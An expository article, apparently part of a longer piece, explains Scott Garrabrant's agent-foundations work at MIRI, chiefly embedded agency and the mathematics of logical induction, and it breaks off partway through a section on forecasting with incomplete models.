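# Scott Garrabrant's frameworks, from logical induction to geometric rationality

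## Who is Scott Garrabrant, and what problem was he trying to solve?

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from December 2015 until mid-2024. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep highly capable artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Between 2016 and 2022, alone or with colleagues, he produced four mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents: logical induction, Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and geometric rationality. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions.

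All four belong to agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of what an agent is and how it should reason and decide. MIRI and people who trained around it have done most of this work, which consists of definitions, theorems and puzzles and rarely includes experiments on working AI systems.

Garrabrant explained his motivation at the start of a 2021 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*. He wants to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster, so he tries to work out how to align advanced AI with human interests. To do that, he tries to become less confused about intelligence, optimization and agency. His main strategy is to develop a theory of agents that sit inside the environment they are trying to change. A reader can share his goal but doubt his strategy, and the theorems don't depend on either.

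### From combinatorics to MIRI

Garrabrant earned his doctorate at UCLA in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite structures. The entry *Scott M. Garrabrant* in the MaRDI portal, a research index, lists papers he wrote in the field, including *Permutation patterns are hard to count*.

Garrabrant got into AI through a local discussion group, the Los Angeles meetup for LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In 2013 he began posting on the forum and was working on a scheme for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody had yet proved or refuted. That December he described the scheme to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from the meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person attempting the same thing, and he had published a better proposal in 2012.

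Their shared subject was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already makes true or false but that someone has not computed or proved. For example, most people don't know whether the millionth digit of π is even, though the answer is fixed. In January 2014 Garrabrant invited people to a wine bar to discuss the subject, in *Meetup : West LA Meetup-indexical and logical uncertainty*. By April he and Demski had started a MIRIx group, a local workshop supported by MIRI. The announcement *Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting* proposed two questions for 14 June: how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements, and how it should assign them to statements about its own probabilities.

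The first scheme failed because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability it assigned to B. This can't happen in ordinary probability. Whenever B is true, "A implies B" is also true, so learning the implication rules out only cases in which B is false, and the probability of B can't fall. Garrabrant and Demski had abandoned the scheme by August 2014, when they went to MIRI to compare notes with its researchers.

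Soon afterwards Garrabrant set the Los Angeles group a more concrete target, the Benford test. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody can write out its values beyond the first few. Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many number sequences, gives a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 30%, that the function's *n*th value begins with 1. A good reasoner that can't compute the value should settle on that probability. The test generalises this to any sequence of statements whose truth values no sufficiently fast computation can distinguish from random. The reasoner's probabilities for those statements must converge to the right frequency.

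After six months of failed attempts, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the test in March 2015. He thought it was hacky and ugly, but he became a MIRI contractor to write it up. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) followed in October, and Evan Lloyd, a member of the Los Angeles group, presented the work at the AGI-16 conference the next summer, according to MIRI (2016).

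By then Garrabrant was on the staff. On 31 August 2015 MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced that he would join after finishing his doctorate, and praised him as one of the most impressive attendees of its summer fellows programme. The December newsletter, MIRI (2015), recorded his arrival. MIRI's core research team had only four members in August 2015. Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, also recruited that summer, became his co-authors on logical induction. Garrabrant had its central idea in February 2016 while walking to work. In August 2016 MIRI reported that half its researchers would move to a machine learning agenda while the other half stayed on agent foundations.

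### The standard picture of an agent

The frameworks all start from a few ideas that economists, statisticians and computer scientists share, and one toy example covers most of them. Suppose somebody has hidden one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 or 3. These four numbers form the set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be.

A partition divides the set into non-overlapping parts that together cover it, so it amounts to a question with exactly one answer in each world. "Is the number small or large?" gives the parts {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and "Is it even or odd?" gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Garrabrant used both examples in the talk that MIRI transcribed.

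The product of two sets is the set of all pairs that take one member from each. Here the answers {small, large} and {even, odd} yield four pairs, and each pair picks out exactly one number, so "large and odd" is 3. We can therefore treat the four worlds as a product of two questions. This doesn't work for every two questions. "Is it 0?" and "Is it even?" fail because no number is both 0 and odd. A map is a familiar example of a product, since any east-west position can go with any north-south position, and the two together fix a point. Daniel Filan offered Garrabrant much the same picture in a June 2021 podcast interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*.

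A probability distribution gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3 have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then "even" has probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. In the simplest form of Bayesian updating, someone who learns that the number is small rules out 2 and 3 and rescales the remaining weights, so the probability of 0 rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

Expected utility brings in what the agent wants. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Take a bet that wins 5 dollars if the number is even and loses 5 if it is odd, and let utility equal money. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. Refusing the bet is worth 0, so the standard agent accepts. In general it looks at every available action *a* and picks the one with the highest value of

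$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, U(w),$$

where *w* runs over the possible worlds, *P* is the agent's probability and *U* its utility.

The most ambitious version of this recipe is AIXI, a theoretical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI's possible worlds are all the environments that a computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ gets weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more, and AIXI chooses the actions with the highest weighted average reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI exactly. The model describes an agent that is larger than every world it considers and made of different stuff from those worlds.

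### What goes wrong for an agent inside the world

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant released *Embedded Agency* as a text and as a hand-drawn sequence of posts. A lightly rewritten version came out as a paper in early 2019. *Embedded Agency* remains the best statement of the problem Garrabrant was trying to solve, although it came two years after logical induction.

The survey compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and the only thing he may not know is which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents, including AIXI, "dualistic". Emmy lives in the environment she wants to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can reason about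 and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent like her.

Choice becomes hard to define for Emmy. Alexei can try different inputs to a function and pick the one with the best output, but Emmy will take only one action, and that action is part of the world she is reasoning about. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten, then "I take the five" has probability zero, and calculating the probability of any outcome conditional on taking the five means dividing zero by zero.

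The problem gets worse when proofs replace probabilities. Suppose a program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five.
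2. Then P is true. The first half is plainly right, and the second half holds because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
3. So the existence of a proof of P would guarantee P, and the program's own logic is strong enough to show this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, says that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.

So the proof exists, and the program takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making ten the default. In a design that treats the two options more equally, the outcome depends on the order in which the program looks for proofs. But more thinking doesn't fix this bad choice, because a longer search is what produces it.

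Emmy is also too small to store even one complete world, which is a problem because Bayesian updating works by ruling out false worlds until the true one dominates. Without the truth among her hypotheses, she can still hope to predict nearly as well as the best of them, but she has no guarantee that her beliefs will ever settle or that her conclusions about what causes what will be right.

She is also made of parts, which creates two more problems. She may build a smarter successor and then need a reason to trust it. She may also contain subagents, agents that act as part of a larger one. An agent that wants to save the world might create a subagent whose only goal is to make money, and the two can conflict. (Garrabrant's later frameworks use "subagent" in other senses.) Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four problems as separate, since each overlaps with the others.

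Demski and Garrabrant agree that nobody needs to run AIXI itself, but they argue that having real machines approximate it would solve only one of Emmy's problems, approximate updating, and that the others differ in kind. The five-and-ten program is evidence for this, since more computing power wouldn't fix it. But the program is a toy example, and Demski and Garrabrant describe their survey as informal. How often such problems would affect real machines remains an open question.

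### Why logical uncertainty came first

Garrabrant had started in Los Angeles with the part of the problem where ordinary probability theory fails most visibly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output might depend on an unseen coin toss, in which case the uncertainty is empirical and only looking at the coin will remove it. But if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, thinking alone can settle the matter.

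Probability theory cannot represent the second case. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies φ, as it implies every mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Put another way, π has the same digits in every possible world, so φ has a probability of either 0 or 1 however those worlds are weighted. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this difficulty back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

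Relaxing the rule so that a reasoner must respect an implication only once it has found the proof leaves its earlier probabilities unexplained. The reasoner can't start with fully consistent beliefs either, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich body of mathematics. The remaining option is to start from inconsistent beliefs and update on each new theorem, but Demski and Garrabrant report that such beliefs oscillate wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates. Yet mathematicians routinely hold reasonable opinions about unproved conjectures.

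The usual test of reasonable belief is whether the believer can avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that the believer considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a number is even, and 60 cents for another that returns $1 if it is odd. They will spend $1.20 on the two tickets and get back exactly $1. But a reasoner would have to know all of mathematics to avoid every Dutch book about it. Logical induction weakens the test so that a finite reasoner can pass it.

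Logical uncertainty mattered to people worried about AI. A machine considering whether to rewrite its own code has to predict what the new program will do before running it. The program is fully specified, so the machine's uncertainty is purely logical.

The later frameworks address other parts of Emmy's situation, and they reached readers less formally. The MaRDI portal dates the logical induction paper to 12 September 2016, the Cartesian frames paper to 22 September 2021, and the finite factored sets paper to 23 September 2021. Cartesian frames are older than their paper, since Garrabrant described them to Filan in June 2021 as the previous year's work. Garrabrant's LessWrong post list shows that he published a post on geometric rationality every day for a week, and an eighth a month later.

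| Framework | Date | Question | Main object | Form of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | September 2016 | How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them? | Logical inductor: changing probabilities for logical sentences that no polynomial-time trader (a quickly computable betting rule) can exploit | Paper of over 120 pages with four co-authors |
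| Cartesian frames | 2020; paper September 2021 | How can one divide a world into an agent and its environment, when the world doesn't come with a boundary? | Cartesian frame: a set of agent options, a set of environment options, and a function from each pair of options to a possible world | Sequence of online posts, then a paper |
| Finite factored sets | 2021; paper September 2021 | How can one infer what comes before what, without a list of variables chosen in advance? | Finite factored set: a finite set together with a way of writing it as a product of independent factors | Talk and online posts, then a paper |
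| Geometric rationality | November to December 2022 | When should an agent maximise a probability-weighted product instead of a weighted sum? | Geometric expectation: the exponential of the expected logarithm of a quantity | Eight online posts |

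## What does logical induction prove, and how does the algorithm work?

Logical induction is a test for reasoners who assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and an algorithm that passes the test. The reasoner posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets on the statements. It passes if no quickly computable betting rule can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited sum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the setup in *Stuff That's Happened* as a market in futures on mathematical truth.

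Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that philosophers, logicians and computer scientists had wanted in such a reasoner, and their algorithm has twelve of them. They designed it to have only two: a computer can run it, and nobody can in practice make a Dutch book against it. They then proved that the other ten follow. This is the main argument for taking the criterion seriously, since a badly chosen definition would be unlikely to imply so many of the properties people wanted. A year later, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restated the criterion and the main theorems without the proofs.

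### The work that came just before

The Benford test of 2015 dealt only with statements that look random. In 2016 Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor worked on a harder version of the problem, in which the answer to one question may arrive long after the next question is asked. They looked at frequencies only along subsequences where each answer arrives before the next question.

None of this covered logical relationships between statements. In 2016, Garrabrant, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a condition for these, called inductive coherence. It requires the probability of a contradiction to approach 0. If each statement in an easily generated sequence provably implies the next, the probabilities along the sequence must converge. If each triplet in an easily generated sequence of triplets provably contains exactly one true statement, the sum of the triplet's probabilities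 must approach 1 along the sequence.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical induction covers both halves of the problem, since it implies inductive coherence and gives sensible frequencies for statements that look random.

### The criterion

Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day *n*, the reasoner posts a price ℙₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each share. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%. A market is a computable sequence of these price lists, one for each day.

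A deductive process releases theorems over time. Formally, it is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner has to assign accurate probabilities to sentences before their proofs appear.

A trader is a rule that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day. It is efficient if the number of steps it takes to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares the price of φ with that of "not not φ", which means the same thing. If φ costs 0.40 and "not not φ" costs 0.50, it buys a tenth of a share of the first and sells a tenth of a share of the second. It pays 4 cents, receives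 5, and keeps the one-cent difference whether φ is true or false.

The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't flip a large purchase into a large sale. Otherwise, a trader could make money at every possible price on a sentence χ that is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. The trader would buy χ below 50 cents, when it is true and each share pays a dollar, and sell it at 50 cents or above, when it is false and each share pays nothing. Continuity rules this trader out, because a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

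It remains to say when a trader beats the market. Some shares may never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, so counting cash isn't enough. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in "worlds" instead. A world here is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Many of these worlds are mathematically impossible, but nobody has yet proved enough to exclude them. If Tᵢ is the trader's order on day *i* and 𝕎(…) is the value of its holdings in world 𝕎, minus what it paid, then the trader exploits the market when the set

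$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound excludes traders who win only by taking ever larger risks.

Under this way of counting, a trader can also profit from mistaken prices on undecidable sentences. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5, although neither sentence will ever have a proof. If it could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

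A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

### A trader that makes ten cents at a time

Suppose a short program writes out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. All are theorems, but their proofs get longer and longer. On each day *n*, the market prices φₙ at 0.90. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process has settled the sentence, and then buys a share of the current day's sentence.

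After the first purchase, the trader is 90 cents down in worlds where φ₁ is false and 10 cents up in worlds where it is true. When the proof arrives, only the worlds where φ₁ is true remain. After the second purchase, the trader is at worst 80 cents down and at best 20 cents up. It is never more than 90 cents down, and after 100 settled bets it is $10 up in every remaining world. It can continue forever, so it exploits the market, and a logical inductor therefore can't leave such prices in place.

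The waiting is essential. Suppose φₙ is proved on day 2ⁿ, and a trader that doesn't wait buys a share every day. After 100 days it has spent $90 and only six of the sentences have been proved, so in its worst remaining world it has lost $84. Because this possible loss keeps growing, the trader doesn't count as exploiting the market, even though every bet it makes is good.

As described, the patient trader breaks the continuity rule because it buys a whole share or none. A version that follows the rule buys a full share at 0.90 or below, nothing at 0.95 or above, and a fraction that falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. The same argument works for any other threshold below 1, so the price of φₙ on day *n* must approach 1.

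A patient trader profits slowly, however. If the proof of φₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ, the trader settles its first four bets on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its fifth on day 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one would profit faster. Even so, proving that a trader eventually wins can tell us very little about any particular day.

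### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues first show how to defeat one trader, and then build a single trader that stands in for all the others.

Consider a trader who looks at one sentence and buys 0.6 − *p* shares when the price is *p*. At 0.50 it buys a tenth of a share. At 0.70 it sells a tenth. If the market posts 0.60, the trader does nothing and can't profit. The general recipe is to move each price up by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or down by the number it wants to sell, without letting it leave the range from 0 to 1:

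$$p \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\big).$$

A fixed point is a price that this rule leaves unchanged. Here *T*(*p*) = 0.6 − *p*, so the rule sends every price to 0.6, and 0.6 is the fixed point. In general, a price stays unchanged if the trader makes no trade, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. A trader who buys at 1 pays a dollar for something that can return at most a dollar, and one who sells at 0 receives nothing and may have to pay out. So at a fixed point the trader can't profit in any world.

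When there are many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution as long as the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm can only approximate that solution with fractions, so the trader can gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, or at most $1 over all time.

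There are infinitely many efficient traders, but a computer can list them. Adding up all their orders and treating the total as one big trader fails. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined profit is always zero, even though the first trader exploits the market.

The algorithm fixes this by giving traders budgets. For every trader and every whole number *b*, it makes a copy of the trader that can never be more than *b* dollars down in any world consistent with the theorems proved so far. It shrinks any order that could take the copy past that limit. If the original trader's possible losses always stay below *b*, the copy makes exactly the same trades.

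The algorithm then adds up the copies. The copy of trader number *k* with budget *b* gets weight 2^−(*k*+*b*), and trader *k* joins the sum only on day *k*, so each day's calculation is finite. Since each copy can lose at most *b*, the combined trader can never lose more than

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b \;=\; 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

Now suppose that some efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses are bounded, so one of its copies has a budget large enough that it never restricts the trades. That copy's winnings grow without limit, even when scaled down to its fixed fraction of the combined trader, while all the other copies together can lose at most $2. The combined trader's winnings would then also grow without limit, but the prices are set so that it can gain at most $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the market, and the market is a logical inductor.

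This proves that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, but it explains much less about why a particular price has the value it does on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted in the 2017 version that how their algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent, and that somebody might find a more principled account of the individual steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

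Garrabrant and colleagues write that a logical inductor learns, believes and trusts. These words are shorthand for how its prices change, and the theorems are easier to assess when stated in terms of prices.

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence approaches a limit, written ℙ∞(φ). If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.40 and sell it above 0.60, gaining at least 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share. The theorem doesn't give a date by which the price has settled.

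The limiting prices also form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the theory. Theorems get 1 and refutable sentences get 0. If φ and ψ can't both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. The proofs again show that some trader would profit from any exception. But the prices on a given day can violate the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ alone at 0.01 on day 17, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. A market that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if you changed every price to zero on day 23 alone.

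Logical induction is new in that it can give theorems probabilities close to 1 before their proofs are found. Demski's 2012 scheme was already coherent in the limit, and you can make the probabilities of theorems converge to 1 just by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

The ten-cent trader is the core of the proof of the best-known theorem, provability induction. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

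$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = 1,$$

however long the proofs are. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms don't prove this in general. The sentence "on input *n* the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program proves it. Beyond some point, the market will price each of these sentences close to 1 by day *n*, even if running the program on input *n* would take until long afterwards.

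Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proof, and Hardy checked them. After enough formulas had turned out correct, Hardy had reason to believe new ones that he was still far from being able to prove.

The theorem applies to sequences, so it puts no useful constraint on today's price for a single famous conjecture. It also doesn't carry over from the instances to the general law. For each particular input of the slow program, the price of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on this input" approaches 1. But the axioms don't prove "for every input the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", and by another theorem, the limiting price of an unproved sentence is strictly below 1. Many people would want a reasoner to become certain of a law after seeing it hold in every case, and the logician Haim Gaifman asked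 for this in 1964. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit, so logical induction lacks this property.

Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between sentences. Suppose a program is known to output 0, 1 or 2 on every input *n*. Even if nobody knows which output is correct, the prices on day *n* of the three sentences "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" must approach a total of 1. Otherwise a trader could buy all three when they were too cheap, or sell all three when they were too expensive, and collect the difference once the output was known. The result extends to any linear inequality that an efficient program can generate. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will add up to about 3 long before anyone can tell which three are true.

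### Frequencies and calibration

When a sequence has no pattern that the market or an efficient trader can find, the price converges to the long-run frequency of truth. For example, take the claims that the digits of π are 7 at positions given by the Ackermann function from the Benford test. The price of each claim will eventually reach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. By the theorem, the price should stay near 0.10 until then, provided the digits are unpredictable, which nobody has proved. If an efficient method for guessing them exists, the prices will reflect it.

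A trader may select any infinite subsequence of the sentences, or weight some sentences more than others, and may use the market's own prices to do so. A sequence has "no pattern" if the frequency of truth is the same *p* for every such choice. It is then called pseudorandom with frequency *p*, and the market's prices for its sentences approach *p*.

The converse question is whether the market's prices reflect patterns that aren't there. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the things it prices at 0.80 are true. Logical inductors are calibrated along any efficiently generated sequence of decidable sentences where the fraction of true sentences converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence where it doesn't. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π decides whether a whole block is true or false. Any sensible reasoner prices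 the sentences in a new block at about 0.50. But if the latest block has a billion sentences and all of them are true, the reasoner's past prices look far too low, and if the next block is false, they look far too high. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the average price comes close to the average truth infinitely often. The stronger guarantee holds if you judge the market only on sentences spaced far enough apart for it to learn each answer before pricing the next.

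### Open questions that stay open

A logical inductor never becomes certain about a sentence that the axioms leave undecided. If the price of such a sentence φ drifted towards 0, a trader with a dollar could spend 50 cents when the price fell below 0.50, another 25 cents when it fell below 0.25, and so on, getting at least one share each time. No proof will ever rule out the worlds where φ is true, and in those worlds the trader's holdings grow by at least $1 with every purchase. The trader would therefore exploit the market, even though its shares never pay out.

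If the axioms don't refute a sentence φ, its limiting price ℙ∞(φ) is at least *C* · 2^−κ(φ), where *C* is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences and κ(φ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ (strictly, its prefix complexity). Simpler sentences therefore have a higher minimum price, much like the weighting in AIXI. If you add symbols to the language for unknown bits of data, the limiting prices predict those bits at least as well, up to a constant factor, as the idealised predictor that AIXI relies on. So the framework also covers ordinary uncertainty about the world, though only through prices that no finite computation reaches exactly.

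Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. A logical inductor built on it therefore has a limiting price below 1 for "Peano arithmetic is consistent." But for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "there is no contradiction with a proof of *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" approaches 1. A reasoner with these prices would bet heavily against finding a contradiction in any search somebody could specify, but still wouldn't be sure that none exists.

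### Prices for statements about prices

A computer can calculate the market's prices, so arithmetic can describe them, and the market has to price sentences about its own prices. This is the part closest to the situation of Emmy, who has to reason about a world that contains her.

By the introspection theorem, the market's prices for statements about its own current prices are nearly correct. If the price of φₙ on day *n* is well inside the interval from 0.60 to 0.70, then the price of "the price of φₙ on day *n* is between 0.60 and 0.70" approaches 1 as *n* grows. This guarantee does not hold when the price of φₙ is very close to either end of the interval.

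That small imprecision is how the framework avoids paradox. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 0.50". Its price approaches 0.50, so the market gives a probability of about one half to the claim that its own price is below 0.50. The true price is so close to 0.50 that no efficient trader can make unlimited money from the difference. A person could calculate afterwards which side of 0.50 the price fell on, but by then the market has moved on to the next day.

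The self-trust theorems relate today's prices to later ones. If φₙ costs 0.70 today, then the market's expected value for its price on a chosen later day is also close to 0.70. If the expected price were higher, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. A stronger, conditional version also holds. Roughly, today's price for φₙ, given that its later price will be above 0.80, is at least 0.80. A person who trusts a better-informed expert would treat the expert's opinion in the same way.

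This kind of trust had seemed hard to achieve because Gödel's work rules out strong forms of it for systems that deal only in proofs. The theorem applies to the same algorithm running under the same rules for more time, so Emmy can't use it to decide whether to trust a successor with a different design or a version of herself that someone has altered.

### How long is "eventually"?

Nearly every guarantee so far holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say this in their introduction, where they also mention poor bounds on how fast the prices converge. Nobody can work out better bounds on how fast prices approach their limiting values.

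No program can tell you how many days to run the algorithm before the price of any given sentence is within 0.25 of its limit. A commenter gave the argument in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a discussion thread on the Alignment Forum. If such a program existed, you could run the algorithm for the number of days it gave for each sentence, and sort the sentences into those priced above 0.50 and the rest. Every theorem would go in the first group because its limit is 1, and every refutable sentence would go in the second because its limit is 0. But logicians proved long ago that no program can separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences.

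The thread began with a link to a critical essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who then joined in under the account name IAFF User 240. He objected that the definition of exploitation depends only on whether a trader can win an infinite amount, and not on how quickly the market closes the gap that the trader was using. So each theorem's guarantee starts to hold after its own unknown delay, and there may be no day on which all the guarantees, or even most of them, hold.

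He asked readers to imagine that someone secretly changed the algorithm so that it stopped adding new traders after some absurdly large number. All the theorems in the paper would fail, since each depends on beating every efficient trader, but nobody would live to see a different price. He also compared two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method homes in on the answer. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets arbitrarily close eventually, so it passes the same test of convergence, but nobody would call it a good method. In his view, the logical induction criterion doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of algorithm.

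In the replies in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant, who had written a paper on a related approach to forecasting, said that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit. On this view, the paper is an existence proof that one reasoner can have all these properties together, and efficient related algorithms may be found later. He also argued that it is unreasonable to demand a single waiting time for everything, because neither a Bayesian nor anybody else can distinguish two hypotheses that agree for a million days before then. But he accepted that the criterion on its own is in some sense too weak.

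Another participant proposed a better measure, the total amount a trader can win, regardless of when. No single bound works for every trader, because some trader will always have a hard fact built in to which the market assigns a very low probability. But the algorithm already gives each trader its own bound. With the weights described earlier, the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* can never be more than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars ahead. Suppose the ten-cent trader is tenth on the list and has a budget of $1. It can win at most $6,144, so the market can lose to it at a price of 0.90 at most 61,440 times.

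That is a guarantee about finite numbers, which nostalgebraist's essay had not allowed for. But it depends on the trader's place in the list. If the same trader were at position 1,000, the limit on its winnings would rise above 10^300 dollars. Defenders of logical induction suggested putting simple traders first, on the grounds that simple patterns matter most. Nostalgebraist replied that any good performance would then come from the order, which the criterion doesn't specify. He seems to be right. The criterion accepts any order, so meeting it can't by itself be evidence that an algorithm will perform well in a reasonable time. This doesn't make the proof worthless, and the participants largely agreed about what it establishes.

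### What it costs to run, and what it leaves out

Only the traders have to be quick. The algorithm that sets the prices is slow, because each day it must find prices close to a fixed point and check that the combined trader can't gain more than the permitted amount in any world. Twenty sentences allow more than a million combinations of true and false, and every extra sentence doubles the number. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm inefficient and "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They chose polynomial-time traders partly for mathematical convenience. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation needed, but the market would miss more patterns. The participant who proposed the bound on winnings used logical induction in his own research, but he doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like it, because fixed points are so hard to compute.

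Two of the seventeen properties on the original list are about using computing power well, and the algorithm has neither. They are efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision. A machine considering whether to rewrite its own code, for example, needs a good probability for one statement soon. The algorithm can't direct its computation toward that statement. It updates prices as theorems arrive and traders join, regardless of which statement the machine needs.

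The algorithm doesn't choose actions either. You could use its probabilities to calculate expected utility, but Emmy would still need to know what would happen if she took the bill she is not going to take. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should give sensible answers to such impossible "what if" questions, and they describe their own algorithm's performance on them as interesting but unclear.

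## Who used or extended logical induction?

Logical induction's users are mostly other theorists, because Garrabrant and colleagues didn't expect anyone to run a logical inductor. They compared it with Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable predictor behind AIXI, rather than with the algorithms engineers use for approximate inference. They hoped it would give theorists a standard way to model reasoners who are uncertain about logic, much as probability theory does for uncertainty about empirical facts.

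Some of the people who used or extended logical induction worked at or close to MIRI, and others were university academics. A few outsiders taught or assessed the result without adding to it. Most of the theorists kept the market but used it to price things other than theorems. This works because a trader can profit from a pattern that the prices don't reflect, whether or not the pattern is mathematical.

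### Forecasting with an incomplete model

Eight months after the original paper, Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) replaced mathematical sentences with a stream of observations. Kosoy, who wrote from a MIRI address, was working on Emmy's problem of predicting a world too complicated to be among her own hypotheses. In such a world, the known guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts. Kosoy argues that a very complicated world may still have some simple features, and that a forecaster should at least learn those.

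In an endless string of bits such as 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0, every second bit might repeat the one before it. An unknown process, perhaps an opponent who reads the forecasts, picks the first bit of each pair. An incomplete model of this string is the set of all probability distributions under which the bits in each pair match. The model leaves open which distribution is right. Formally, it is a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of its members is also a member.

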